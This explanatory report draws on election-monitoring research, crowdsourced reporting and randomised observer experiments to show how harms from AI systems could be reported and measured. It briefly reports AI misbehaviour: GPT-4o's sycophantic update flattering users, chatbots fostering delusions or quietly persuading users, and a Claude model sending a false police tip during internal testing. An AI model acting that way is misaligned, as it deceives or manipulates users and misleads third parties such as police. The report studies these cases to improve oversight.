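Organisers also can't always demand a full record. Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in many countries, even for someone who only wants to report it, so volunteers must not save or forward it. Of the 12 systems, only AIID's gave guidance on this.

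Someone also has to decide which reports are valid. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes an event at which 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged their reports and awarded cash prizes. Such a panel knows the model well, but an independent network could hardly let a provider be the only judge of complaints about its own product.

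AIID's editors record public allegations without trying to settle every one, according to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). An editor first checks that a submission describes a specific event and a harm that happened or was narrowly avoided. The harm must also be one that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A wrong answer that nobody relied on normally doesn't qualify.

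The editor then searches for an existing record, so that a second news article about the same event doesn't become a second incident. At least one source has to support the date, the system, the harm and how it happened. Editors add words such as "allegedly" where the facts are uncertain, and finish with a 60-second check of the whole record. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* explains that, for one of the site's classifications, two people assess each incident independently before others review their work.

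This produces a careful register of published allegations, but a volunteer network would often receive private reports with no published source, so its staff would have to collect the evidence themselves. They would also need to count faults and occurrences separately, because Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular chatbot can fail many people in almost the same way. If ten users each receive the same bad advice, that is one fault with ten occurrences, but if ten people post the same user's screenshot, there is still only one occurrence.

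### False reports written by AI

AI makes it easy to write a long, convincing report about something that never happened. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program built into many phones, cars and televisions, ran into this problem early. In 2019 they began paying people who found security holes in curl. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the scheme uncovered 87 genuine vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. For years, more than 15% of the reports were correct. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, and by July of that year about a fifth of all submissions were what he calls "AI slop".

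Each report took three or four people perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. Even at half an hour each, the work spent per genuine vulnerability rose from 10 to 13 hours to between 30 and 40 hours when the share of correct reports fell from 15% to 5%.

Simple defences failed. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI. They admitted it in three or four reports, then stopped. People he banned could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. He considered charging a fee to submit a report, but worried that it would keep out people with real findings. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

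Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports had stopped being a problem by April and genuine vulnerabilities again made up 15% to 16% of submissions, although almost everyone was now using AI to find or describe them. Ending the payments may have helped, but developers from more than 25 other projects reported the same trend in an informal poll, so better AI tools were probably a large part of the reason.

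The developers were now getting too many good reports, at about twice the 2025 rate. They took a break in July 2026 and accepted no vulnerability reports that month. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. A network that watches for urgent harms couldn't close for a month, so it shouldn't invite more reports than its staff can check.

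Fake reports about chatbots would be harder to detect than fake reports about curl. Stenberg's team can test a claim against the program's source code, but outsiders can't inspect ChatGPT that way. They also can't reject a transcript for sounding AI-written, since a genuine one would too. Organisers therefore shouldn't pay for each report, and they should prefer transcripts hosted on the provider's website to files a user could have edited.

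### Sorting reports automatically

Software can reduce how much volunteers have to read. In *Scaling Crowdsourced Election Monitoring*, Magomere and Hale (2025) trained language models on 14,181 previously labelled reports from Kenya's 2017 and 2022 elections. The models first separated informative reports from opinions and other noise, then sorted the informative ones by subject, such as security, voting or counting.

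They measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the reports the software picks that are informative, and recall is the share of all informative reports that it picks. The best models scored 77.5% on the first step and 74.6% on the second.

The software identified informative English reports with 68% precision and 73% recall. If 340 of 1,000 English reports were informative, about the same share as in the Kenyan data, the software would forward 365 reports to volunteers, 248 of them informative, and discard the other 92 informative ones. Volunteers would have just over a third as many reports to read, but they would miss 27% of the informative ones.

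Recall was 52% in Swahili, but the test included only 87 Swahili reports. If the recall figure is right, the software would discard almost half of the informative Swahili reports, and problems in Swahili-speaking areas would look rarer than they were.

The models also did worse in a new country. On reports from Nigeria's 2023 election, the best score for sorting by subject was 59% with no Nigerian training examples and 63% with 105 of them. On reports about counting and results, which matter most for detecting fraud, the same model scored 35% and 44%.

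Magomere and Hale used much smaller models than today's best, so current ones would probably do better. AI incident reports are already sorted in similar ways. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a way to link new AIID submissions to related incidents, and MIT uses a language model to classify the database's reports by cause and severity. But sorting a report by its content doesn't establish whether it is true. A vivid, invented story about stolen ballot boxes would count as informative, and volunteers would still have to verify it.

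Organisers can at least measure what the software misses by reading a random sample of the reports it discards. In the English example, a random sample of 100 of the 635 discarded reports would contain about 14 informative ones. Checking each language separately would show whether the software was missing more informative reports from some groups than from others.

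## What open calls for reports find and miss

Checking can remove false reports, but problems that nobody reported will still be missing. The number of reports an open call receives depends on the public's attention and willingness to report, as well as on how much goes wrong.

### What a count of reports measures

Before a harm becomes a report, someone has to be exposed to it, notice it and bother to report it. On average,

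reports = exposure × frequency of harm × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

For a chatbot, exposure is the number of conversations, and the frequency of harm is the share that go wrong. The chance of reporting applies only to harms somebody has noticed.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in March and one in 10,000 is harmful, or 1,000 in total. Users notice half of these and report 4% of those they notice, so the organisers receive 20 reports. In April the provider fixes part of the problem, and the rate falls to one in 20,000. The same month, a newspaper prints the address of the reporting website, and users start to report 16% of the harms they notice. Users notice 250 of April's 500 harmful conversations, and the organisers receive 40 reports, twice as many as in March, even though half as many conversations were harmful.

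Dividing by the number of conversations wouldn't reveal the improvement, because that number hasn't changed. The organisers would need to know that users had become four times as likely to report, which they can't work out from the reports alone. A volunteer panel could help, since its members could say which harmful conversations in their records they had also reported.

Receiving no reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If users notice and report only one harm in 1,000, 3,000 harms would still produce no reports about 5% of the time. If users can't notice the harm, any number of cases could occur without a report.

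### The record in Kenya, Russia and Nigeria

Kenya's Uchaguzi platform, run by the non-profit Ushahidi, invites citizens to report on elections by text message and social media. In 2013 it gathered over 4,000 reports, according to Wamda's *Kenya's Elections #TechFail* (2013). They included 469 about voting problems, 452 about security and 751 about "positive events", such as police promoting peace.

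*Uchaguzi* (2015), a master's thesis, compared 2,300 of that year's text messages with the findings of the Carter Center, an American organisation that sent observers. The messages gave a relevant picture of election day. People wrote about whether they could vote smoothly, security, bribery and intimidation, but much less about formal procedures. This fits the formula, because any voter can notice a bribe, but few know how officials should seal a ballot box.

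By 2022 the platform was receiving more reports than its volunteers could handle. *Uchaguzi-2022* (Mondini, Kotonya and colleagues, 2024) describes 14,169 reports that volunteers sorted by topic and another 86,000 that they never sorted. Two-thirds of the sorted reports were opinions. Only 1,541, or 11%, were about counting and results, security, voting, polling stations or staff.

Even some of those were probably opinions. An expert relabelled 500 reports and chose the same topic as the volunteers for only half, although the sample deliberately included many reports from the rarer and harder categories. In about half of the disagreements, the expert thought the report was merely an opinion. For example, volunteers had labelled as a counting irregularity one voter's suspicion that the head of the electoral commission wanted the election annulled.

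GIGA's *Paper Ballots with Digital Transparency* (2022) credits Ushahidi with verifying 11,000 reports that year. "Verified" probably means that volunteers had reviewed a report and judged it fit to publish. On that reading, they verified about 11% of what came in. The figure can't mean 11,000 confirmed events, because only 4,728 of the sorted reports were anything other than opinions, and adding the roughly 1,600 questionnaires that the dataset leaves out still keeps the total well below 11,000. Nobody has published the share that turned out to be true.

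Most of the reports with a known location also came from Nairobi and the surrounding counties, and 98% were in English. The way people can report affects who does so. *The 3 Vs Crowdsourcing Framework for Elections*, a Kenyan guide (Sambuli, Crandall and colleagues, 2013), points out that rural Kenyans may be more likely to send a text message than to post online, because texting is cheap and simple. If organisers need a representative picture, the guide suggests training chosen people at randomly selected sites, which is close to what citizen observers already do.

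The timing of reports follows the news. Uchaguzi received a surge of reports in late July 2022, two weeks before the vote, when police at Nairobi's airport arrested three Venezuelan employees of Smartmatic, an election-technology company. Few of the people who sent those reports can have seen anything themselves.

In Russia, the Golos movement ran an online Map of Violations until it shut down in 2025. Golos (2022) published 1,824 reports during that year's regional and local elections. Of these, 754 (41%) came from Moscow and none came from Karachay-Cherkessia, a republic in the Caucasus, even though its capital was electing a city council. The lack of reports is weak evidence of a clean election, because independent observers who had managed to get into polling stations in the Caucasian republics had recorded numerous irregularities. Golos warned that its counts reflected how active observers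 and voters were in each region. Moderators screened the reports before publication, but Golos described them as possible violations and did not say how many had been confirmed.

Reports can also become less frequent as elections get worse. Golos recorded some 2,000 violations on the first day of voting in the 2021 parliamentary election, according to DW's *Reports of voting violations mar Russia elections* (2021). On the first day of the March 2024 presidential election, Golos (2024) received 97 calls and 268 online messages. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the fall is large. Golos attributed at least part of it to there being virtually no real observation at polling stations in 2024, because nearly all the observers represented either Vladimir Putin or the official Civic Chambers. A year earlier, Golos had noted that it was learning less about the vote count because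 there were fewer independent observers.

Nigeria's elections of April 2011 produced far more material. Asuni and Farris, in *Tracking Social Media*, describe a centre in Abuja that tracked 455,914 text messages, posts and photographs from an estimated 70,000 people, about one in every 1,000 registered voters. Lagos was heavily represented, while large rural areas along the eastern and western borders were almost blank on the map. Volume peaked around the presidential election, partly because people were tweeting about the violence that followed it in the north.

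The centre compared some of the polling-station results people had posted with the official ones and found them very close, but it compared too few to show how accurate the reports were. One text accused a state governor of allowing Christians to kill Muslims, and Asuni and Farris think messages like it may have contributed to killings.

Other reports were useful leads. One woman tweeted that a senatorial candidate was having results forms filled in at a private house, and two observer groups sent trained people to check.

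Reclaim Naija, one of the Nigerian platforms, passed messages directly to the electoral commission. iRevolutions' *Proof* (2014), a blog post, summarises a study of Reclaim Naija's nearly 30,000 reports by Catie Bailard and Steven Livingston. They found that the number and type of reports were correlated with higher turnout in the presidential election. They suggest that officials learned from earlier reports which polling stations were short of staff or materials, and could fix the shortages in time. They also looked for signs that newspapers had supplied the same information and found none. However, this is one observational study. Areas with many reports may have had keener voters to begin with, and ballot stuffing would also raise official turnout.

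IAmLagos, a small volunteer group, got better coverage by doing more than issue an open call. It systematically contacted voters throughout the wards of Lagos, explained how to post results and offered prizes. By the election for governor, it covered 80% of the state's polling units.

### The Colombian experiment

The best evidence for open reporting comes from Colombia's mayoral elections of October 2019. Garbiras-Díaz and Montenegro (2022), in *All Eyes on Them*, used Facebook advertisements to reach over 4 million potential voters. J-PAL's *The Impact of Citizen Monitoring on the 2019 Mayoral Elections in Colombia* explains the design. The researchers randomly assigned 698 municipalities, more than half the country, to four groups:

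- One group saw the address of a website where people could report irregularities anonymously to the Electoral Observation Mission (MOE), an independent Colombian organisation.
- One saw an appeal to report irregularities, without the address.
- One saw both the address and the appeal.
- The comparison group saw only a reminder of the election date, which was also in the other three advertisements.

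The campaign targeted adult Facebook users from three days before the vote to one day after. Because the comparison group also saw an advertisement about the election, a reminder to vote can't explain the differences between the groups. The researchers also sent letters about the campaign to a random subset of candidates, with help from the Attorney General's Office.

J-PAL gives the increases in both absolute and percentage terms, so it is possible to work out roughly how many reports there were with and without the reporting advertisements:

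| Outcome per municipality | Without | With | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one report | 28% | 37% | 33% |
| Average number of reports | 0.56 | 0.90 | 61% |
| Chance of at least one report with hard evidence | 16% | 23% | 44% |
| Average number of reports with hard evidence | 0.20 | 0.37 | 85% |

A mass advertising campaign slightly raised the share of reports with hard evidence, from about 36% to 41%, though such a campaign might be expected to bring in mostly gossip. The increase came mainly from the advertisements that included the website's address, which suggests that many people were already willing to report but didn't know where.

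Irregularities fell as reports rose. The chance that the news media mentioned an irregularity in a municipality fell by 8 percentage points, with the largest drop in vote-buying. The chance of a discrepancy in the official voting records fell by 11 points. These real data show the same pattern as the chatbot example. If there were fewer irregularities and 61% more reports, the number of reports per irregularity must have risen by more than 61%. An analyst who saw only the reports sent to MOE would have concluded that the advertisements increased irregularities.

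Irregularities fell further where candidates had received a letter, so the candidates' caution probably explains part of the effect. Candidates the researchers had identified as more prone to cheating lost 3.8 percentage points of the vote. The researchers attribute between 11% and 77% of that loss to the drop in irregularities.

The campaign was also cheap. Moving the vote share of such candidates by one percentage point cost $0.45 per polling station, compared with over $500 for sending observers. But that comparison covers only one benefit. Advertisements can't produce an independent estimate of the result, and the reports reached the authorities because MOE already existed and passed them on.

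The experiment measured irregularities through news coverage and voting records, and candidates may have switched to methods that neither would catch. The campaign added only about one report for every three municipalities, far too few to measure fraud in any one place, even though it seems to have reduced fraud overall. Detecting that effect required random assignment and measures of irregularities separate from the reports.

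### Incident databases and the news

Public records of AI harms draw mostly on journalism. The AI Incident Database has collected over 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, *Move Fast and Mend Things*, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to search international news and lists over 17,000 incidents. AIAAIC, an independent register of AI incidents and controversies, also works largely from published sources.

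The OECD's total is about ten times as large as the AI Incident Database's, but the gap reflects how they collect cases more than the amount of harm. The OECD uses software that can scan headlines all day, while the AI Incident Database has human editors who merge articles about the same event.

Relying on the news adds two steps to the formula. A journalist has to hear about the harm, and an editor has to think it is worth a story. If one noticed harm in 100 reaches a journalist and one in ten of those becomes an article, the databases will contain one noticed harm in 1,000. The proportion will be much higher for a death or a lawsuit than for a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time.

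Dai and colleagues add that most entries describe news events, often involving misuse, and contain little information about how a particular system behaves. While they were writing, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The case is serious, but the entry records what the police did and can't be used to work out how often the software misidentifies people.

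### How scattered users exposed a fault in GPT-4o

In April 2025, users drew attention to a fault in ChatGPT without the help of journalists or a reporting system. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, they began posting examples of the chatbot flattering them and agreeing with almost anything, behavior known as sycophancy. Some had asked about their own work and found the answers worse, even on quantitative questions. Others tested the chatbot on purpose, for example by having it write speeches for unpleasant fictional characters. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release, but it noticed once enough people made the same complaint, and it withdrew the update.

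Every factor in the formula was unusually high. The update went to the default model, so a very large number of people were exposed to it. The fault affected all kinds of conversations, and users could recognise it without special knowledge. Reporting it was easy and even fun, because the replies were absurd enough to make good posts. Dai and colleagues point out that likes and reposts on Twitter then served as an aggregation system by showing that many people had the same complaint.

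At about the same time, Reddit users were describing partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the update, so withdrawing it couldn't have resolved them. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. They suspect this was mainly because the problem was harder to fix, but also because Reddit threads and magazine articles tell one person's story at a time, which makes it easier to treat each case as an exception.

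### From single complaints to patterns

Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system called aggregated individual reporting, so that people no longer have to rely on complaints that happen to spread online. They first described it in 2025 and revised the proposal in June 2026. People affected by a particular AI system would report bad experiences, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action agreed in advance, such as an investigation or a return to the previous version. Dai and colleagues know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

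The main model for open calls for reports is VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. In 2021 doctors began to notice heart inflammation in people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers later used VAERS reports, among other data, to establish that the elevated risk was mainly in younger men, a pattern no single doctor or patient could have seen.

By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to answer the customer. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns. They conclude that somebody has to be responsible for examining the reports as a group.

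Choosing who runs the call for reports involves a trade-off. A provider knows when it changed the system and can fix problems, but it can ignore the findings. An outside group can put pressure on the provider through the press or the courts, but has little information beyond the reports. An organisation that buys the system is somewhere in between. For example, a hospital group that uses an AI note-taker can collect its doctors' complaints and take them to the supplier.

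None of this removes the problem of unequal reporting, although there are ways to reduce it. Drug-safety monitors often compare shares of reports instead of counts:

ratio = (share of this product's reports that concern the fault) / (share of other products' reports that concern it)

Suppose 12% of reports about one chatbot (60 of 500) concern dangerous medication advice, compared with 2% of reports about its rivals (40 of 2,000), a ratio of 6. The ratio doesn't change if the first chatbot has more users, or users who complain more about everything, because that increases all its reports by the same proportion. But the ratio will mislead if its users talk to it about medicines more often, or if a newspaper has just run a story about its medical advice.

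Another approach is to assume a limit on how much the likelihood of reporting a harm varies between groups. Dai and colleagues mention an earlier method for detecting discrimination that does this. Suppose Black applicants make up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but send 50% of the complaints about its algorithm. They complain at four times the rate of other applicants. If the organisers assume that no group is more than twice as likely as another to report the same harm, they can conclude that harm is at least twice as common among Black applicants, but only if the assumed limit is correct.

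Organisers could measure the effect of publicity by copying the Colombian design, advertising the reporting website in randomly chosen cities and comparing the number of reports with other cities. A chatbot usually works the same way in every city, so any extra reports would mostly come from the advertising. In elections, however, candidates in each city can change their behaviour when they learn of the advertising campaign.

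### What 575,000 Reddit posts can and can't measure

Researchers can look for complaints that people have already posted instead of asking for reports. In October 2026 Rowe and colleagues published a study, done at Google, of 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A version of Google's Gemini picked out 575,000 that described harm from AI, summarised them and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

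The categories covered the risks on established expert lists and added more specific ones, including distinct kinds of privacy violation. Complaints about privacy and security breaches by agents were growing, as were posts about employers adopting AI too early and about grief after a company discontinued someone's AI companion. A committee listing risks might easily have left out that grief, so the method seems good at finding new risks. It also works quickly. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum that could have detected a rise in posts about therapy and companionship soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

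The 575,000 posts are not a count of harms, however, because Rowe and colleagues deliberately included fears about AI if the writer was clearly distressed, and they didn't try to check whether the events had happened. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

The software made mistakes too. Two researchers checked 50 posts that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Only 35 of the accepted posts described harm from AI, and one of the rejected posts did. Rowe and colleagues therefore report that the software found 97% of the relevant posts, or 35 of 36. But half the posts in this sample were rejected ones, whereas the full collection had about nine rejected posts for every accepted one. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was relevant, the software missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found about 400,000, or 80%. Both percentages depend on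 a single missed post, so the true share could be a good deal higher or lower.

The trends have a further weakness. Rowe and colleagues selected the 1,000 forums with the highest proportion of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then collected posts from those forums since the start of 2025. This would include forums where the subject had recently become popular and leave out any where people had discussed it in 2025 and then lost interest, so some of the growth could come from the selection. Choosing forums from the whole period would be a simple way to test this.

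### Harms that users cannot or will not report

Some harms would produce few reports even if everyone knew where to send them. The most obvious examples are patterns across many users, such as a bank's biased loan refusals. An applicant who can't see the bias can still help expose it by complaining about her refusal for any reason and giving her ethnicity, which lets the organisers compare groups. But they learn nothing from an applicant who accepts her refusal as fair.

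Persuasion is harder to detect this way. A user who notices a chatbot pushing a political view can complain, but one whom it has persuaded will probably think they have learned something. A more persuasive chatbot could therefore generate fewer complaints. Relatives sometimes notice what the user doesn't, and Dai and colleagues suggest letting them report as well. In one of their examples, someone reports that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. But relatives are unlikely to notice a slight change in someone's opinion of a tax or a candidate. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not and compare their views afterwards.

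People also have good reasons not to report misuse they took part in. A fraudster won't report the chatbot that helped him, and his victims normally can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages they received, or which one. An employee who pasted customers' medical records into a chatbot and later saw them leak would have to admit her own mistake to report it. Anonymous reporting, which MOE offered in Colombia, might persuade her to come forward, but it wouldn't persuade the fraudster.

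Finally, an AI system can harm people who have never used it. In July 2026, during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, one of its Claude models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. No member of the public was using the model at the time. The tip was marked as spam, and even an officer who had read it would probably have found nothing to connect it to an AI system. The case became public when Anthropic reported it in October.

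If a customer's agent did the same thing, the customer could find the message in the agent's record of its actions. But he would have little reason to read that record if the agent had finished its task, and he might not want to tell the police that his software had misled them. A monitoring network could instead ask police forces, shops, website owners and others who receive such messages to keep the suspicious ones and pass them on. It would still usually need the provider's logs to confirm which system had sent them.

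## Whether observers deter misconduct or move it

In Colombia, inviting voters to report fraud seems to have reduced it, but some candidates may have switched to methods that nobody was counting. Trained observers may also move fraud rather than prevent it, since a party that finds an observer at one polling station can stuff the ballot box at the next. Researchers call it displacement when misconduct moves to places, times or forms that nobody is watching. Field experiments have found both deterrence and displacement, sometimes in the same election.

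### What random assignment measures

Observer groups tend to send people to stations that are easy to reach or where they expect trouble. These stations may differ from the rest anyway, so a gap in results between watched and unwatched stations is weak evidence of the observers' effect. If a lottery assigns the observers, the two groups of stations should be alike on average before anyone arrives. Suppose the ruling party then gets 40% of the vote at watched stations and 50% elsewhere. The best explanation is that observers prevented fraud that would have added about ten points to the party's share. Total fraud is probably higher, because some people cheat in front of observers.

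Armenia's 2003 presidential election came close to this design by accident, because international observers went to polling stations chosen more or less at random. Good Authority, a political science website, quotes Susan Hyde's finding that the incumbent's average first-round share of the vote was 6% lower at the stations observers visited. He missed an outright win by 0.52%, so the observers may have caused the runoff.

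This reasoning assumes that an observer at one station has no effect on any other. Suppose a party plans to add 50 false votes at each of 100 stations, 5,000 in total, and observers go to half of them. The party manages only 20 false votes at each watched station, so it loses 1,500. It then adds half of those at the unwatched stations, which now have 65 each. Comparing watched and unwatched stations shows a gap of 45 votes per station, but the total has fallen by only 750, or 15 per watched station. If the party had moved all 1,500 votes, the gap would have been 60 and the total would still have been 5,000.

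Deterrence can also spread to unwatched stations. Party workers who hear about one observer may worry that there are others and cheat less everywhere. The simple comparison between watched and unwatched stations then understates how much fraud the observers prevented.

To separate these effects, researchers randomise at two levels. They randomly choose which constituencies get observers, then which stations within those constituencies. This leaves some unwatched stations near observers and others in constituencies with no observers. In the example, the unwatched stations near observers would have 65 false votes each and the others would have 50, so the displacement would be visible.

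### Ghana 2008: registrations that moved down the road

In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln applied this design to Ghana's registration of new voters in August 2008. Registering twice was fairly easy because Ghana had no national identity card and officials couldn't check who people were. Parties drove supporters to registration centres in vans and buses. The electoral commission expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly two million. Some of the excess, but probably not all, came from people who had lost their cards and mistakenly registered again.

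The experiment covered 868 electoral areas, the subdivisions of a constituency. A coalition of Ghanaian observer groups, CODEO, sent observers to 13 randomly chosen constituencies and none to 26 others. Within the 13, a lottery picked 77 of the 276 areas for unannounced visits. The first visits lasted an hour or two, and later ones up to a full day. Rain and confusion over the schedule kept observers from some places, but they reached 65 of the 77 areas.

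The number of registered voters had grown by an average of 25.7% since 2004. Ichino and Schündeln estimated three effects on that growth:

- It was 3.5 percentage points lower in areas with an observer than in other areas of the same constituency, a reduction of about one-sixth.
- It was 2.7 points higher for each observer in another area within 5 km.
- It was 4.1 points lower throughout constituencies that had observers.

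Registration in an unwatched area with one watched neighbour therefore grew by 1.4 points less than in an area in a constituency without observers (4.1 minus 2.7). In a watched area with no watched neighbours, it grew by 7.6 points less than in an area in a constituency without observers. When Ichino and Schündeln ignored distance, they found a difference of 1.6 points between watched and unwatched areas, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that some watched areas were near each other, so they also received registrations displaced from their neighbours.

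A later survey gives little sign that observers reduced registration by making officials stricter with honest applicants. In areas that had observers, about 60% of officials said that registration staff asked for identification, compared with 56% elsewhere, although many of these officials had not worked there during registration. Stricter officials would also not explain why registration rose in neighboring areas.

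Overall, Ichino and Schündeln estimate that observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. If the same effects held nationwide, the figure would be about 87,000, but the 13 constituencies weren't a representative sample. Fewer than 50,000 votes decided the presidency that year, although a false registration doesn't necessarily lead to a vote.

This net benefit is uncertain. A watched area lost 3.5 points, but each of the roughly three other areas within 5 km gained 2.7, or about eight in total. Locally, observers may therefore have moved more registrations than they stopped. The overall reduction depends on the 4.1-point effect across whole constituencies, which is the least certain of the three estimates (a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time).

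### Ghana 2012: how many stations to cover

Four years later, CODEO worked with researchers on a larger experiment, this time on election day. Hanson describes it in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a brief for the research network EGAP. A lottery determined whether each constituency would have observers at 30%, 50% or 80% of its polling stations. The public learned which stations had observers only when the polls opened. The experiment covered 60 constituencies and 2,310 stations, 1,292 of which were supposed to have an observer.

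In the main study, *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (2017), Asunka, Brierley and colleagues found less fraud and less violence at watched polling stations. They argue that local politics affected which kind of misconduct moved to unwatched stations. Fraud moved in party strongholds, where a party has the contacts to organise it, while violence moved in competitive constituencies, since sending a few thugs to another station takes less organisation.

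The study's appendix gives figures for the unwatched stations, where displacement should appear. Turnout stands in for fraud, because ballot stuffing raises it.

| At unwatched stations | 30% coverage | 50% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidation, competitive constituencies | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| Intimidation, party strongholds | 14% | 4% | 6% |
| Turnout, competitive constituencies | 92% | 86% | 85% |
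| Turnout, party strongholds | 87% | 85% | 86% |

In competitive constituencies, intimidation rose from 4% of unwatched stations at the lowest observer coverage to 30% at medium coverage, which is the clearest sign of displacement. It fell to 10% at 80% coverage, probably because party workers had few unwatched stations left to go to. The 4% figure is uncertain, however, because only five competitive constituencies had the lowest coverage.

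The fraud results are harder to interpret. In strongholds, turnout was about 84% at watched stations and between 85% and 87% at unwatched ones. If parties had moved more ballot stuffing to unwatched stations as coverage rose, turnout there should have increased, but it stayed almost flat. The design may have hidden some displacement because every constituency in the experiment had observers. If parties were already moving fraud at 30% coverage, turnout at unwatched stations was inflated from the start, and displacement would then shrink as coverage rose. The small drop from 87% fits this, but it is well within the margin of error.

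In competitive constituencies, turnout at unwatched stations fell by six or seven percentage points as coverage rose. This looks more like deterrence spreading than fraud moving, although the margin of error is again wide. Hanson calls displacement in the strongholds "very large", which is hard to reconcile with the turnout figures in Asunka and colleagues' appendix. He also reports that fraud was about 60% less likely at watched stations, while overvoting (more votes than registered voters) rose by only 13% at unwatched stations in districts with many observers. On those figures, observers reduced fraud overall.

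### Afghanistan 2010: a letter about photographs

Observers in Ghana could deter fraud only where party workers saw them or heard about them. In Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010, Callen and Long tested whether a letter could also deter fraud. Their paper, *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015), describes a method called photo quick count. Staff photograph the results forms posted at a polling centre before officials add up the votes, then compare them with the figures published afterwards, which should be identical if the count was honest.

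Callen and Long compared the results forms posted at 346 Afghan polling substations (rooms within a polling centre, each with its own form) to the forms that reached Kabul. The figures had changed at nearly four-fifths of the substations. Most often, someone had added votes for some candidates and subtracted votes from others. At one substation, the posted form recorded votes for several candidates and the form that reached Kabul recorded none.

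The experiment covered 471 polling centres in 19 provincial capitals. During voting, researchers delivered letters to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres, announcing that someone would photograph the results the next day and explaining why. The researchers then went to all the centres with cameras. Candidates' representatives damaged election materials at 18.9% of the centres without a letter and 8.1% of those with one. Votes for powerful candidates fell from about 21 to about 15 per polling location.

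The photographs are weaker evidence. Staff photographed only 20% of the forms at centres with letters and 15% at the others, because many managers never posted the forms or someone tore them down. The letter seems to have persuaded some managers to post their results, so the two sets of photographs aren't strictly comparable. Callen and Long therefore calculated the smallest and largest effects the letter could have had, given the missing forms. They estimate that it reduced altered votes by 9 to 17 per substation for candidates connected to the provincial official in charge of adding up the votes, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

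The letters also seem to have deterred cheating at nearby centres. Powerful candidates lost about seven more votes at a polling location if another centre within a kilometre had received a letter. The opposite happened between neighbouring areas in Ghana in 2008, and the difference in secrecy may explain why. Ghanaian party agents could see which registration centres had an observer and drive to another. In Afghanistan, only the researchers had the list of centres in the experiment, so a manager who hadn't received a letter couldn't tell whether it was safe to cheat at his centre.

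The researchers worked only in the safest centres of provincial capitals, so the letters might have had less effect in areas that warlords or insurgents controlled. The photographs also can't reveal vote buying or ballot-box stuffing, so a warning about photographs gives nobody a reason to stop doing either.

### Two Russian experiments with different answers

Two experiments in Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011 appear to contradict each other. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013) describes the better-known experiment, by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and three colleagues. The group Citizen Observer sent volunteers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations, chosen at random. The organisers kept the locations secret from officials and volunteers until the last possible moment.

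United Russia, the ruling party, officially won 46.6% of the vote in Moscow. Its share was 10.8 points lower at stations with observers. The researchers estimated from this gap that at least 635,000 of its votes in the city were fraudulent. Displacement can't account for much of the gap, since observers covered only 5% of stations. Even if the party had shifted every vote it lost at those stations to the other 3,008, its share at the unobserved stations would have risen by only about half a point.

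The observers had this effect under poor conditions. They reported violations serious enough to compromise the count at 43 stations and couldn't get a copy of the official count at another 38. Officials expelled many of them before the end. Petrova suspects that people who planned to cheat were a little afraid when observers were there.

Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 cities. In *Election observer effects*, they found only small effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote.

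One possible explanation is that Moscow had more ballot stuffing to prevent than most of the 21 cities. If fraud at polling stations adds three points to a party's share in a city, even perfect observers can't reduce that share by more than three points. Observers at polling stations also wouldn't stop cheating that happens elsewhere, such as when officials add up the votes.

The observers may also have been less intimidating. Democracy International's *Golos Impact Evaluation* (2013) examined the work of Golos, the group behind the Map of Violations, in the same election. Some of the 768 observers may have belonged to Golos. Russian law admitted only political parties and the media to polling stations, so Golos accredited its observers as reporters for its own newspaper. They introduced themselves to the head of the station but wore nothing to identify them to anyone else. About 2,000 of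 them covered 4,000 stations, so many can't have stayed all day. Party observers were already at most stations, so few of the "unwatched" stations really had no observers.

Yet Democracy International found that United Russia averaged 36.8% at stations with a Golos observer and 42.5% at other stations in the same neighbourhoods. Golos had chosen stations at random within each neighbourhood, which makes the comparison fairer, but it covered a larger share of stations in some neighbourhoods than in others. If United Russia was weaker in the neighbourhoods with more coverage, a plain average would show a gap even if the observers had prevented no misconduct.

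In the presidential election three months later, Vladimir Putin's share of the vote was 56.8% at stations with Golos observers and 57.7% at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. By then the government had put webcams in every polling station and tens of thousands of people had volunteered to observe, so there were hardly any unwatched stations to compare.

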